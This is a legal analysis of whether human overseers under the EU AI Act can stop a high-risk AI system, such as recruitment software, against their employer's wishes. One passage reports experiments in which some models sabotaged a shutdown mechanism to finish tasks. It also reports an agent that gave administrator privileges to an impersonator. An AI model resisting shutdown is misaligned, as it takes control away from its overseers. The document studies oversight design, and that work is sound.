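# Whether human overseers under the EU AI Act can stop a system against their employer's wishes

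## The rules, the people involved and the dates

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores loan applicants. Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to build it so that a person can override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint people to oversee it and to make sure they have the authority they need. These overseers are usually employees, who ordinarily have to follow their employer's instructions. No article of the Act expressly covers a disagreement between an overseer and their employer.

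In an invented example, a company uses software to screen job applications and has assigned a personnel officer to oversee it. The officer notices that the software is rejecting applicants who have career breaks on their CVs, and stops it. The head of personnel has a hiring deadline and wants the software running again.

### Why the recruitment software is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under an EU product-safety law listed in Annex I and that an outside body must assess before sale, as with many medical devices. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to credit. A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Mondaq's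 (2026) summary of draft guidelines that the European Commission issued on 19 May 2026.

The software in the case falls under Annex III. Point 4(a), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". Two examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page are close to the case. The first is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can review or override its recommendations. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the rankings remain a primary input to the decision. The second tool runs background checks and raises alerts for, among other things, "unexplained employment gaps". By contrast, software that only files CVs in a searchable database or books interviews falls under the exception.

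An employer therefore cannot take its screening software out of the high-risk class by appointing an overseer. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing for employers from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also concludes from the draft guidelines that human involvement alone does not change the classification. The guidelines are not binding, but Mondaq expects regulators to treat them as a benchmark.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

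The provider is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation using the system "under its authority" in a professional capacity. Both definitions are in Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with the latest changes marked. In the recruitment case, the software firm is the provider and the hiring company is the deployer. If the hiring company had developed the software itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both, and would have to build the stop function as well as appoint a suitable overseer.

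The Act has no defined term for the overseer. "Overseer" is shorthand here for the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", the phrase in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*. The deployer assigns the oversight and, under paragraph 2 of the Commission's *Article 26*, must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Companies will mostly look for such people among their own staff, so the deployer is usually also the overseer's employer.

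Overseers need not be employees. Article 26 calls for natural persons and does not mention an employment contract, so a deployer could give the job to a freelancer, whose position would depend on a contract for services. A company might also hand its recruitment to an agency that runs the software under its own authority. The agency would then be the deployer, and an officer at the hiring company who disliked the results would have no role under Article 26. A sole trader who uses a high-risk system may have nobody else to appoint, in which case no conflict with an employer would arise.

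Article 26 mentions employers once, in paragraph 7, which requires "deployers who are employers" to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The paragraph covers workers subject to the system, such as staff whose shifts it allocates, and gives no rights to the employee who oversees the system.

The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that enforces the Act against providers and deployers. The Commission's AI Office takes over this role for some systems, mainly where one corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on. National regulators still supervise deployers outside that group, so the hiring company in the case would ordinarily answer to a regulator in its own country.

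### One European regulation, many national employment laws

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it takes effect in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it into law. It ends with the standard formula, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Companies in Lisbon and Warsaw will have to comply with the same Article 26.

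Employment law is mostly national. The EU sets minimum standards in particular fields, usually through directives, which each state has to write into its own law. National statutes, collective agreements and individual contracts govern the rest, including the employer's power to tell employees how to do their work (the right of direction), the limits on that power and the remedies for unfair dismissal. So if the head of personnel orders the officer to switch the software back on, EU law determines what "authority" means in Article 26, but the consequences of disobeying depend largely on the law of the country where the officer works.

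Under Article 26(3), the duty to appoint suitable overseers does not affect the deployer's other obligations under EU or national law. Article 2(11) also lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allow collective agreements that do the same. A national law or collective agreement could therefore give overseers stronger rights than the Act does.

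### Four senses of "can stop"

Whether the personnel officer can stop the software depends on which of at least four senses of "can" is meant. An officer who can stop it in one sense may not be able to in another.

1. *The button works.* When the officer uses the stop function, the software comes to a halt in a safe state. This depends on the provider's design and on how the company set the software up, including whether the officer's account has access to the function.
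2. *The employer's rules allow it.* The officer's job description, the company's oversight policy or a manager's instruction permits the officer to use the function, perhaps without asking anyone first.
3. *The law gives the overseer a power that the employer may not cancel.* A manager's order to leave the software running would not remove the officer's power to stop it.
4. *The overseer is safe from punishment.* The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise disadvantage the officer for having stopped it.

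In the recruitment case, the facts show only that the officer was technically able to stop the software by pressing the button. Suppose the company's own policy also allowed this. An employer can normally withdraw a permission it has given, so the officer might be allowed to stop the software on Monday and forbidden to do so on Tuesday. A legal power is different because the employer cannot withdraw it.

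An overseer can also have protection from dismissal without the power to keep a system stopped, or the reverse. A country's law might forbid the company to dismiss an employee who halted a system in good faith, and still let the head of personnel restart it a minute later. Another overseer could hold a power to stop the system that nobody in the company may lawfully cancel, but be dismissed for using it and spend two years in a labour court trying to get reinstated.

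Commentary on the Act does not always distinguish these senses. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 sets "a capability standard", meaning that the human must be able to override the system, not just be present. This is a correct reading of the design requirement, but it leaves open who may forbid the human to use that ability. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, also argues that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned someone and trained them. This seems too strong, since an inspector can also test the stop button and read the written policy. It is more convincing about unwritten instructions. If the head of personnel informally tells staff not to touch the software before the deadline, the file will still contain a record of the overseer's assignment and a training certificate.

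### When the duties begin to apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The duties for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the law's most consequential change.

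| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the new dates. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III together, apart from one provision about Commission guidelines. This postpones both Article 14, which is in Section 2, and Article 26, which is in Section 3. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which copies the consolidated Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows the same grouping. The wording of the two articles did not change, because the Omnibus amends Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27 but none of those in between.

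The legislators' stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready. The Omnibus also widens the Commission's task of writing guidelines to expressly cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. Those guidelines could clarify what "authority" means, but they would not bind a court.

For many overseers, nothing will change on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. If the recruitment software was on the market in November 2027, the company could buy a copy in 2029 and have no duties to the officer under Article 26, so long as the design had not changed significantly. How long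 this lasts will depend on how regulators treat software updates, since few vendors go years without changing a product. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Omnibus takes machinery out of the group of products to which Articles 14 and 26 apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions it must carry over. The law could therefore require an AI-controlled machine to have a stop function without requiring the employer to give authority to the worker who oversees it. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the Article 14 requirements where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.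 Neither change affects recruitment software.

Until the new dates, the Act requires little of the hiring company concerning its overseer. Article 4, which already applies, requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and the Omnibus added that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Discrimination and data protection laws already apply to the rejected applications, but they do not make the officer an overseer under the Act.

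No court appears to have ruled on Article 14 or Article 26. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two cases that, to the best of Smith's knowledge, are the first before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. In both, the Sofia District Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret EU law. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out a dispute over a mobile phone contract, in which the Sofia court asked whether a customer may demand an explanation of automatically generated invoices. The other dispute is between two insurers, and the evidence includes an expert report produced with the help of software. Several questions in that case touch on human verification, but they rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions. Neither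 request covers what an overseer may do or whether an employer can prevent it. For now, any answer has to come from the wording of the Act, comparable laws and commentators.

The insurers' case could still matter to overseers. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, reports that the Sofia court also asked whether a national court may request an interpretation of provisions that are in force but not yet applicable. If the Court of Justice answers yes, a labour court hearing a dispute like the personnel officer's might be able to ask it about Article 26 before December 2027, provided the answer was relevant to that dispute.

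## What the override and stop functions in Article 14(4) require

There is no court ruling to rely on, so this section starts with the wording of Article 14. The article mainly concerns the first sense of "can stop", whether the stop button works, and it follows the pattern of product safety law.

### From the provider's design to the instructions for use

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for this. Under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the recruitment case, the risk is discrimination, because women are more likely than men to have taken a career break to look after children.

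Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The provider of the recruitment software could therefore put a stop button on the officer's screen, or specify that the customer's IT department must always be able to cut the software off from the applicant database. In the second case, the officer can stop the software only by persuading the IT department, which answers to the same employer.

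The provider must assess these measures in the technical documentation, which it prepares before sale (Annex IV), and describe them to the deployer in the instructions for use (Article 13(3)(d)). Neither provision mentions the stop function, and Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, finds both weak. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that they apply before anyone uses the system and that the only technical measures they name are those that help people interpret its output.

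The instructions could still matter a good deal to the overseer, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow them when using the system. If the instructions for the recruitment software require that the overseer be able to pause it without asking anyone, a company that made the overseer get permission first would be departing from them, and so arguably breaching the Act. This is probably the closest that Article 14 comes to constraining the employer. But Article 13(3)(d) does not oblige the provider to include such a requirement, and the provider's customer is the employer, not the overseer.

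### "Are enabled": a requirement on the product

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do: understand and monitor the system, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override the output (point (d)), and stop the system (point (e)). Under the paragraph's opening words, as reproduced in the European Commission's current text, the system must be "provided to the deployer in such a way that" overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things.

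Read literally, Article 14(4) places a duty on the provider when it supplies the system. Overseers appear only in the description of what the system must enable them to do. Similarly, if a rule required vans to have a brake pedal within the driver's reach, a manufacturer who sold a van without one would break the rule, but a delivery firm that told its drivers to brake less would not.

The Act uses different language from Article 14(4) where it gives individuals a right. Under Article 86, a person affected by certain AI-assisted decisions "shall have the right to obtain" an explanation from the deployer. Article 85, which has the word "right" in its heading, provides that anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act "may submit complaints" to the market surveillance authority. Article 14(4) uses neither wording, and it does not give the overseer a right to stop the system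 or forbid the deployer to interfere.

The drafting history supports the same reading. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) compares the successive drafts up to the provisional agreement of early 2024. The European Parliament wanted deployers to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 itself, to the extent that they control a system. The negotiators dropped this and kept the separate duty to appoint suitable overseers, now in Article 26(2). Under the Parliament's version, the hiring company would have had to comply with Article 14 directly, and an order not to use the stop button would have been much easier to challenge.

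Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace the Act's focus on providers to the EU's approach to product safety. They criticise this focus in the case of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, because the provider must make overseers aware of the bias but it arises in the deployer's workplace. The stop function has the same problem, since the provider must supply it but the pressure not to use it comes from the employer.

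There is a respectable argument for a more generous reading. Point (d) requires that overseers be able "to decide", and recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to the overseer deciding "if, when and how to intervene". An officer does not decide if a manager has already settled the matter. A court that gave weight to the protective aim in paragraph 2 might find this persuasive. But a provider cannot control what its customer's managers tell their staff, so it would be strange to hold the product defective because of a manager's order. The argument is stronger when applied to the deployer's own duty to give overseers authority.

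The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" adjusts what the provider has to supply. A ranking tool that runs only when someone opens it may need no special stop function, because closing it is enough, but software that sends out rejections day and night needs one. Griesel and Matschak note that the drafts did not explain these terms, but they expect the demands to be high in general because every system under Article 14 is high-risk. The phrase does not help the employer much, because it does not let a deployer decide on the day that stopping would be disproportionate.

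### Overriding a result and stopping the system

Point (d) covers decisions about a particular situation or output. Point (e) covers the operation of the system as a whole. The Act does not define the verbs it uses, but in the recruitment case they would naturally mean something like this:

| Function | Point | What the personnel officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Not use the system | (d) | Reads the applications for one vacancy without it |
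| Disregard an output | (d) | Ignores a low score when drawing up the shortlist |
| Override an output | (d) | Changes an applicant's status from "reject" to "interview" |
| Reverse an output | (d) | Withdraws a rejection after it has taken effect |
| Stop the system | (e) | Halts the screening of all applications |

Overriding one result to move an applicant back onto the shortlist is ordinary personnel work, and few managers would object. But it doesn't help the next applicant with a career break. The officer is worried about a pattern, and to correct it through overrides, they would have to find and change every affected result while the software kept producing more. If the software emails rejections automatically, an override may come too late. Stopping the software deals with the pattern but also delays unaffected applications, so the head of personnel is more likely to object.

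A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) uses a smart insulin pump as a running example. In one scenario, a fault corrupts the blood readings, so the AI proposes the wrong dose. A doctor who rejects that dose has overridden one output. If the fault remains, the next dose will probably be wrong too, and the sensible step is to stop the automatic dosing. The guide covers points (d) and (e) separately, under "autonomy to decide" and "interruption". It describes both as part of people's autonomy over the system, which is different from autonomy from an employer.

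Point (e) is better read as requiring a way to halt the system, because a system that nobody can halt would be hard to describe as effectively overseen. The text says overseers must be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system *or* interrupt it. On a literal reading, a provider might offer only the first, such as a setting that lowers the weight given to career breaks, with no way to halt the software. But Griesel and Matschak take the provision to demand a stop or panic button, and Perez calls it the one place in the Act that requires a built-in capacity to halt. "Built-in" may be slightly too strong, since paragraph 3 lets providers leave some measures to the deployer.

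There is no settled way for an inspector to check whether these requirements are met. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two methods. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists. Or researchers could watch overseers use the system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs and step in when they should. The second method is far more informative but also far more expensive. Even then, a trial with no manager waiting for the results would show little about whether the officer could use the button under a hiring deadline.

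### Halting in a safe state

The Commission's 2021 proposal required a stop function but did not include the words "in a safe state". The Parliament's version added them, and they remain in the final text. Griesel and Matschak illustrate the need for them with a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation. If someone simply switched it off, the patient could die. A safe halt would presumably mean that the system sounds an alarm and hands over to a conventional monitor before it shuts down. For the insulin pump, the safe state might be a fixed background dose set by the doctor, since a patient who depends on the pump cannot go without insulin for long.

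Engineers have long dealt with the dangers of abrupt shutdowns. Perez describes chemical plants, where a sudden stop can cause the release of gas or pressure it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish between cutting the power at once and slowing the machine under control before cutting the power.

For recruitment software, "safe" has to refer to fundamental rights, because nobody is in physical danger. A reasonable safe state would keep every application, send no further rejections and leave undecided cases for a person to handle. A halt would not qualify if it left the applicants with career breaks in the rejected folder and the letters still went out. The better the provider designs the safe state, the weaker the employer's argument that stopping the software would do more harm than leaving it on.

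The Parliament's version of point (e) also contained an exception to the stop function for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or would harm the system's performance, judged against the generally acknowledged state of the art. The negotiators left the exception out. Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand, because in some medical uses a machine may act faster or more precisely than the person interrupting it. Their concern is serious, but the requirement of a safe state and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" already address much of it. The exception would also have caused trouble outside medicine, because "performance" is a broad word and a company with a hiring deadline could have argued that almost any interruption harms performance.

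### What the button may not reach

The recruitment software probably runs on the provider's servers and serves many companies. Pressing "stop" would presumably halt it only for the hiring company, since a provider could hardly let one customer's personnel officer switch it off for everyone. Even within that company, the halt may be incomplete. The software may already have sent its scores to the company's applicant database, and a separate email service may be holding a batch of rejections to send later. Whether the database and email service are part of "the system" that has to come to a halt depends on how the provider has defined it.

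Perez focuses mainly on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, where this difficulty is greatest. When an AI model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and a program with access to the mail account sends it. Someone can therefore halt the activity by closing the account or withdrawing the program's password, whatever the model produces. But the developer, the deployer and the company running the servers may each control only some of the points where the activity can be stopped, so stopping it at one can leave it running at another. Stopping also does not undo what the system has already done.

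An agent may also interfere with the stop function. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These set-ups were artificial, and Perez notes that the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a test with realistic, harmless scenarios. Software that only scores CVs is unlikely to behave this way. For agents, though, the results suggest that the stop function should operate outside the model, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop.

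A system can also stop for someone who has no authority to stop it. In a case Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop function therefore needs a way to recognise who may use it. In a company, this usually means user accounts and permissions, which the employer's administrators set up and can change.

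Perez argues that a law of stopping has to settle four things: what it is technically possible to interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Article 14(4)(e) deals with the first. Perez finds no rule in the Act on who may order a halt or on what evidence, and no public authority has any power over the stop button. Other safety laws go further. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to guarantee that every employee had the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and that the qualified operator in charge of a unit had the authority to order one. Unlike Article 14, that rule addresses the employer and specifies who decides.

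### The draft European standard

Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems, replacing a request from 2023. Providers do not have to follow such standards, but once the EU has formally recognised one, a system that complies with it counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

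The draft standard on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3:2026. Older commentary cites it as EN 18229-1 because human oversight used to share Part 1 of the series with logging and transparency, as shown in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) entry for the earlier draft. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, this enquiry stage is followed by a formal vote, publication and an assessment.

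The contents list from DIN shows that the draft has a clause on "designated person intervention functions", divided into disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". These functions closely follow points (d) and (e). The term "designated person" ties the stop to whoever holds the oversight role, not to any employee who sees a problem, but it does not settle whether that person's manager may forbid them to use the stop. Another heading, "Overload and conflict", comes under risk management, next to reaction times, so it more likely concerns competing demands on the overseer's attention than a dispute with the employer. The only heading about independence concerns the people who check matches in remote biometric identification, for which Article 14(5) has special rules.

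The standard is in any case unlikely to contain a rule about employers. BSI, the British standards body, describes the draft on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means providers. The standard would influence the hiring company through the instructions for use. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary that uses the standard's old number, the German electrical engineering association VDE expected the standard to specify what the instructions must contain, including organisational measures and the competence the deployer's designated people need. A provider could use that part of the instructions to require that the overseer be able to stop the system without prior approval.

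## Whose authority it is: Article 26(2) and the employer's freedom to organise oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a stop function, but it does not require the employer to let anyone use it. Whether the head of personnel can forbid the officer to stop the software therefore depends largely on what "authority" means in Article 26(2), which lists it alongside competence, training and support, and on how much freedom Article 26(3) leaves the employer to organise oversight.

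### What the authority has to be enough for

Article 26(2) does not specify what the authority must be necessary for, but two recitals do. Recital 73 refers to the authority "to carry out that role", and recital 91 to the authority "to properly fulfil those tasks", meaning human oversight and implementing the instructions for use. Since those tasks include overriding outputs and stopping the system, an officer who may only send a memo to the head of personnel probably lacks the necessary authority, however well trained they are. Recitals guide courts in interpreting the articles but cannot create duties alone.

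The other language versions, which are equally authentic, do not settle whose authority it is. The German text uses "Befugnis", a power or permission to act, and the French uses "autorité". Under both words, an employee's authority can come from a statute or from a manager.

Paragraph 3 favours the employer by preserving the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", in the European Commission's copy of the text, but it ties this freedom to implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The company can therefore decide who oversees the software, on which days and with what reporting line. If it blocks one of the provider's measures, it is no longer organising that measure's implementation, so paragraph 3 gives it much less help.

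That leaves three ways to understand the overseer's authority. It could belong to the employer, who delegates it to the overseer, or it could belong to the overseer. Or the employer could be free to arrange oversight as it likes, so long as the overseer can still intervene.

### How "authority" came into the article

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned the overseer's authority only in a recital, not in the articles. The articles already included an early form of Article 26(3), which preserved the deployer's discretion in organising its resources. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, called the proposal's oversight requirement the first general and sharply worded one in European law, and asked what it covered, when it applied and who had to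 carry it out.

Sterz and colleagues credit both the Council, which represents the national governments, and the Parliament with moving the requirement into an article. The reference to authority seems to have come from the Council. The Parliament's version, as Griesel and Matschak report it, called for overseers who were competent, qualified and trained and had "the necessary resources". The final text keeps the Council's "authority" and adds "support", which may derive from the Parliament's reference to resources.

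An overseer can have plenty of time, staff and training and still not be allowed to act. Since the negotiators chose "authority" over a text about resources, a court should give the word a meaning beyond resources. But none of the three versions barred deployers from instructing overseers. The drafting history therefore supports a real power to intervene but gives little support for independence from the employer.

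Griesel and Matschak also find a forerunner in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. They paraphrase the guidelines as requiring the person exercising oversight to have the authority needed for the assignment. But the passage is about public enforcers and their mandate, so it is a weak precedent for an employee of a private company.

### Authority on loan from the employer

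On this reading, the employer can restrict or withdraw the officer's authority, just as a board can change the €10,000 limit on the contracts a buyer may sign.

The Act's wording gives this some support. It defines the deployer as using the system "under its authority", which makes the deployer the obvious source of an employee's authority over the system. The French version also repeats the word, but the German version defines the deployer by its responsibility ("Verantwortung"), so the repetition is only modest evidence.

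Paragraph 10 of the same article provides a better argument. Police forces that want to use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority "whose decision is binding". If they do not get it, they must stop using the system immediately. The legislators evidently knew how to make someone else's decision bind a deployer, but they wrote no similar rule for overseers. They also did not copy the rule in data protection law that employers may not instruct data protection officers on how to do their job.

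Employers also have a practical reason to keep the power to withdraw an overseer's authority, since overseers make mistakes and some may act in bad faith. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides its high rankings of people of colour. If the university could not withdraw this person's authority, it would have to let the discrimination continue.

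These arguments make it likely that the authority comes from the employer, but they do not show that the employer can reduce it to nothing. If the employer could, any amount of authority it chose to give overseers would be enough, and the word "necessary" would have no effect.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a case of this kind in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices there used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If an employer were entirely free to withdraw this authority, such a prohibition would be an ordinary change in what it delegates, and would leave nobody in the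 office able to correct the algorithm.

That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of oversight. Article 14(2), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight cannot catch those risks if managers can switch it off whenever it is inconvenient.

### A power of the overseer's own

The opposite reading relies on the principle of effectiveness. EU courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives a provision practical effect, and a power has very little practical effect if a manager can cancel it at the moment of use. On this reading, the authority must belong to the officer, because otherwise a manager could override it to meet a hiring deadline.

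Griesel and Matschak come closest to saying that overseers have an independent power. They read the wording now in Article 26(2) as placing demands on overseers' "personal expertise and intervention rights", but only in passing, and they do not discuss what happens if the employer objects. In the same passage they complain that the rules give providers and deployers the greatest possible leeway, which they doubt is appropriate for high-risk systems. They also find it unclear how many overseers a deployer needs, or whether it can give the job to third parties. They are therefore better described as critics of the Act's flexibility than as supporters of an independent power.

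Sterz and colleagues offer a fuller account of what effective oversight takes. They argue that an overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
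- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

They connect Article 26(2) with causal power and epistemic access. They also warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a broken stop button or a workplace where the person's actions are disregarded by default. If the head of personnel reversed an officer's every stop within minutes, the officer would be in much the same position as one with a broken button.

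This is a strong argument that overseers need real power, but it does not establish whether that power belongs to them or to their employer. The officer can make just as much difference with the employer's permission as with a statutory right, for as long as the permission lasts. Sterz and colleagues also accept that the amount of power needed depends on the context. For a tool that assesses university applications, they suggest it might be enough if the overseer can overwrite or disregard its output and report problems to the provider. Recruitment software is very similar to that tool, so their account does not clearly guarantee the officer the power to stop the system.

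Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the overseer as a switch rather than a gate. A process cannot get past a gate without the person's approval, whereas a process with a switch runs by itself until the person intervenes. By their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to intervene so as to reduce risks substantially, and they list authority among the conditions that make this position meaningful. However, they aim to provide a general vocabulary and say that they are not interpreting the Act's own terms.

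Giving overseers an unconditional power to stop a system also carries risks, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives, as Laux (2023) points out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that such failures will happen. The EDPS summarises the principles as including limited terms of office, decisions by more than one person and accountability before the law. Giving one employee an irrevocable power to stop a system would fit these principles about as badly as giving one manager an unlimited veto.

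The main legal difficulty is that a court would have to invent much of the overseer's power to stop a system against the employer's wishes. Article 26 has no rule on how long the power lasts, who may restart the system or whether the company may replace the overseer. The legislators would probably have included such rules if they had meant to create an independent office inside every deployer. They also kept paragraph 3, which such a power would largely defeat.

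### Free to choose the means, bound to a minimum

On the remaining reading, the employer chooses the person and the procedure, but breaches the Act if those choices leave the overseer unable to intervene. "Necessary" then sets a minimum, and paragraph 3 leaves the company to decide how to meet it. This reading fits the wording of both paragraphs better than the alternatives and serves the purpose in Article 14(2).

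Whether an overseer who needs approval can still prevent harm depends largely on how quickly the harm can occur. A company might require the officer to get a colleague's agreement before stopping the software. If the colleague answers within the hour and the rejection emails go out overnight, the officer can still prevent the harm. If the same rule applied to an insulin pump, the patient could die before the colleague answered.

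The company might instead let only the head of personnel stop the system. Article 26(2) refers to "persons" in the plural, so the job can be split this way, with the officer still correcting individual results. But the head of personnel would then be an overseer too, and would need the competence, training and support for the role. Giving the power to a busy executive who has never used the software would not satisfy the Act.

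Another weakness of this arrangement is that an overseer's duties can conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting candidates who look less suitable. For such cases, Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers, so that someone outside the daily process reviews the overall pattern of results. Article 26(2) does not require this, but layered oversight would help the company show that somebody had both the authority and a reason to use it.

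The three readings lead to different results under Article 26(2), leaving aside any limits in national law:

| What the company does | Authority on loan | Overseer's own power | Required minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the officer to use the stop function | Permitted | The ban has no effect | Breach, if nobody else can stop the system in time |
| Requires approval before each stop | Permitted | The requirement has no effect | Permitted if approval comes in time |
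| Restarts the software against the officer's wishes | Permitted | The officer must agree | Uncertain; a breach if it reverses every stop without considering the reasons |
| Appoints a different overseer | Permitted | Uncertain | Permitted if the new overseer has real authority |

The third row shows the weakness of the minimum. If the head of personnel reviews the officer's reasons once, disagrees and restarts the software, the officer still had authority and used it. If this happens every time, the authority is only formal. The Act has no test for when the first situation becomes the second.

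According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, a 2026 chapter on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, groups the requirements for effective oversight into three categories: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. Fink has also described civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them, and calls this setting the human up for failure. An overseer who understands the problem but isn't allowed to act on it is in an equally bad position. Including authority among the requirements fits the idea that overseers must be given a minimum of it, but is also compatible with their having a power independent of their employer.

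### The test in data protection law

A similar minimum already exists in EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Organisations often try to avoid this rule by having a person sign off the result. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, this works only if the person's involvement is more than token and they have the authority and competence to change the decision.

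The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that reviewers must be allowed to overrule the algorithm, and that formal permission may not be enough if they meet obstacles in practice, such as a strict hierarchy. One of its examples is an intermediary who assesses insurance claims and instructs the reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

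Under this test, the organisation is free to arrange its reviews, but an empty review does not count as human involvement. If the hiring company forbids the officer to change rejections, they may count as solely automated, in which case the applicants can invoke Article 22. Using a separate scoring tool does not necessarily avoid this. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, these rules apply now.

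Baum and Laux argue that the GDPR's wording concerns only whether a person was part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which is more demanding. If a reviewer under the GDPR must be able to change the result, an overseer with "authority" under the AI Act should be able to do at least as much.

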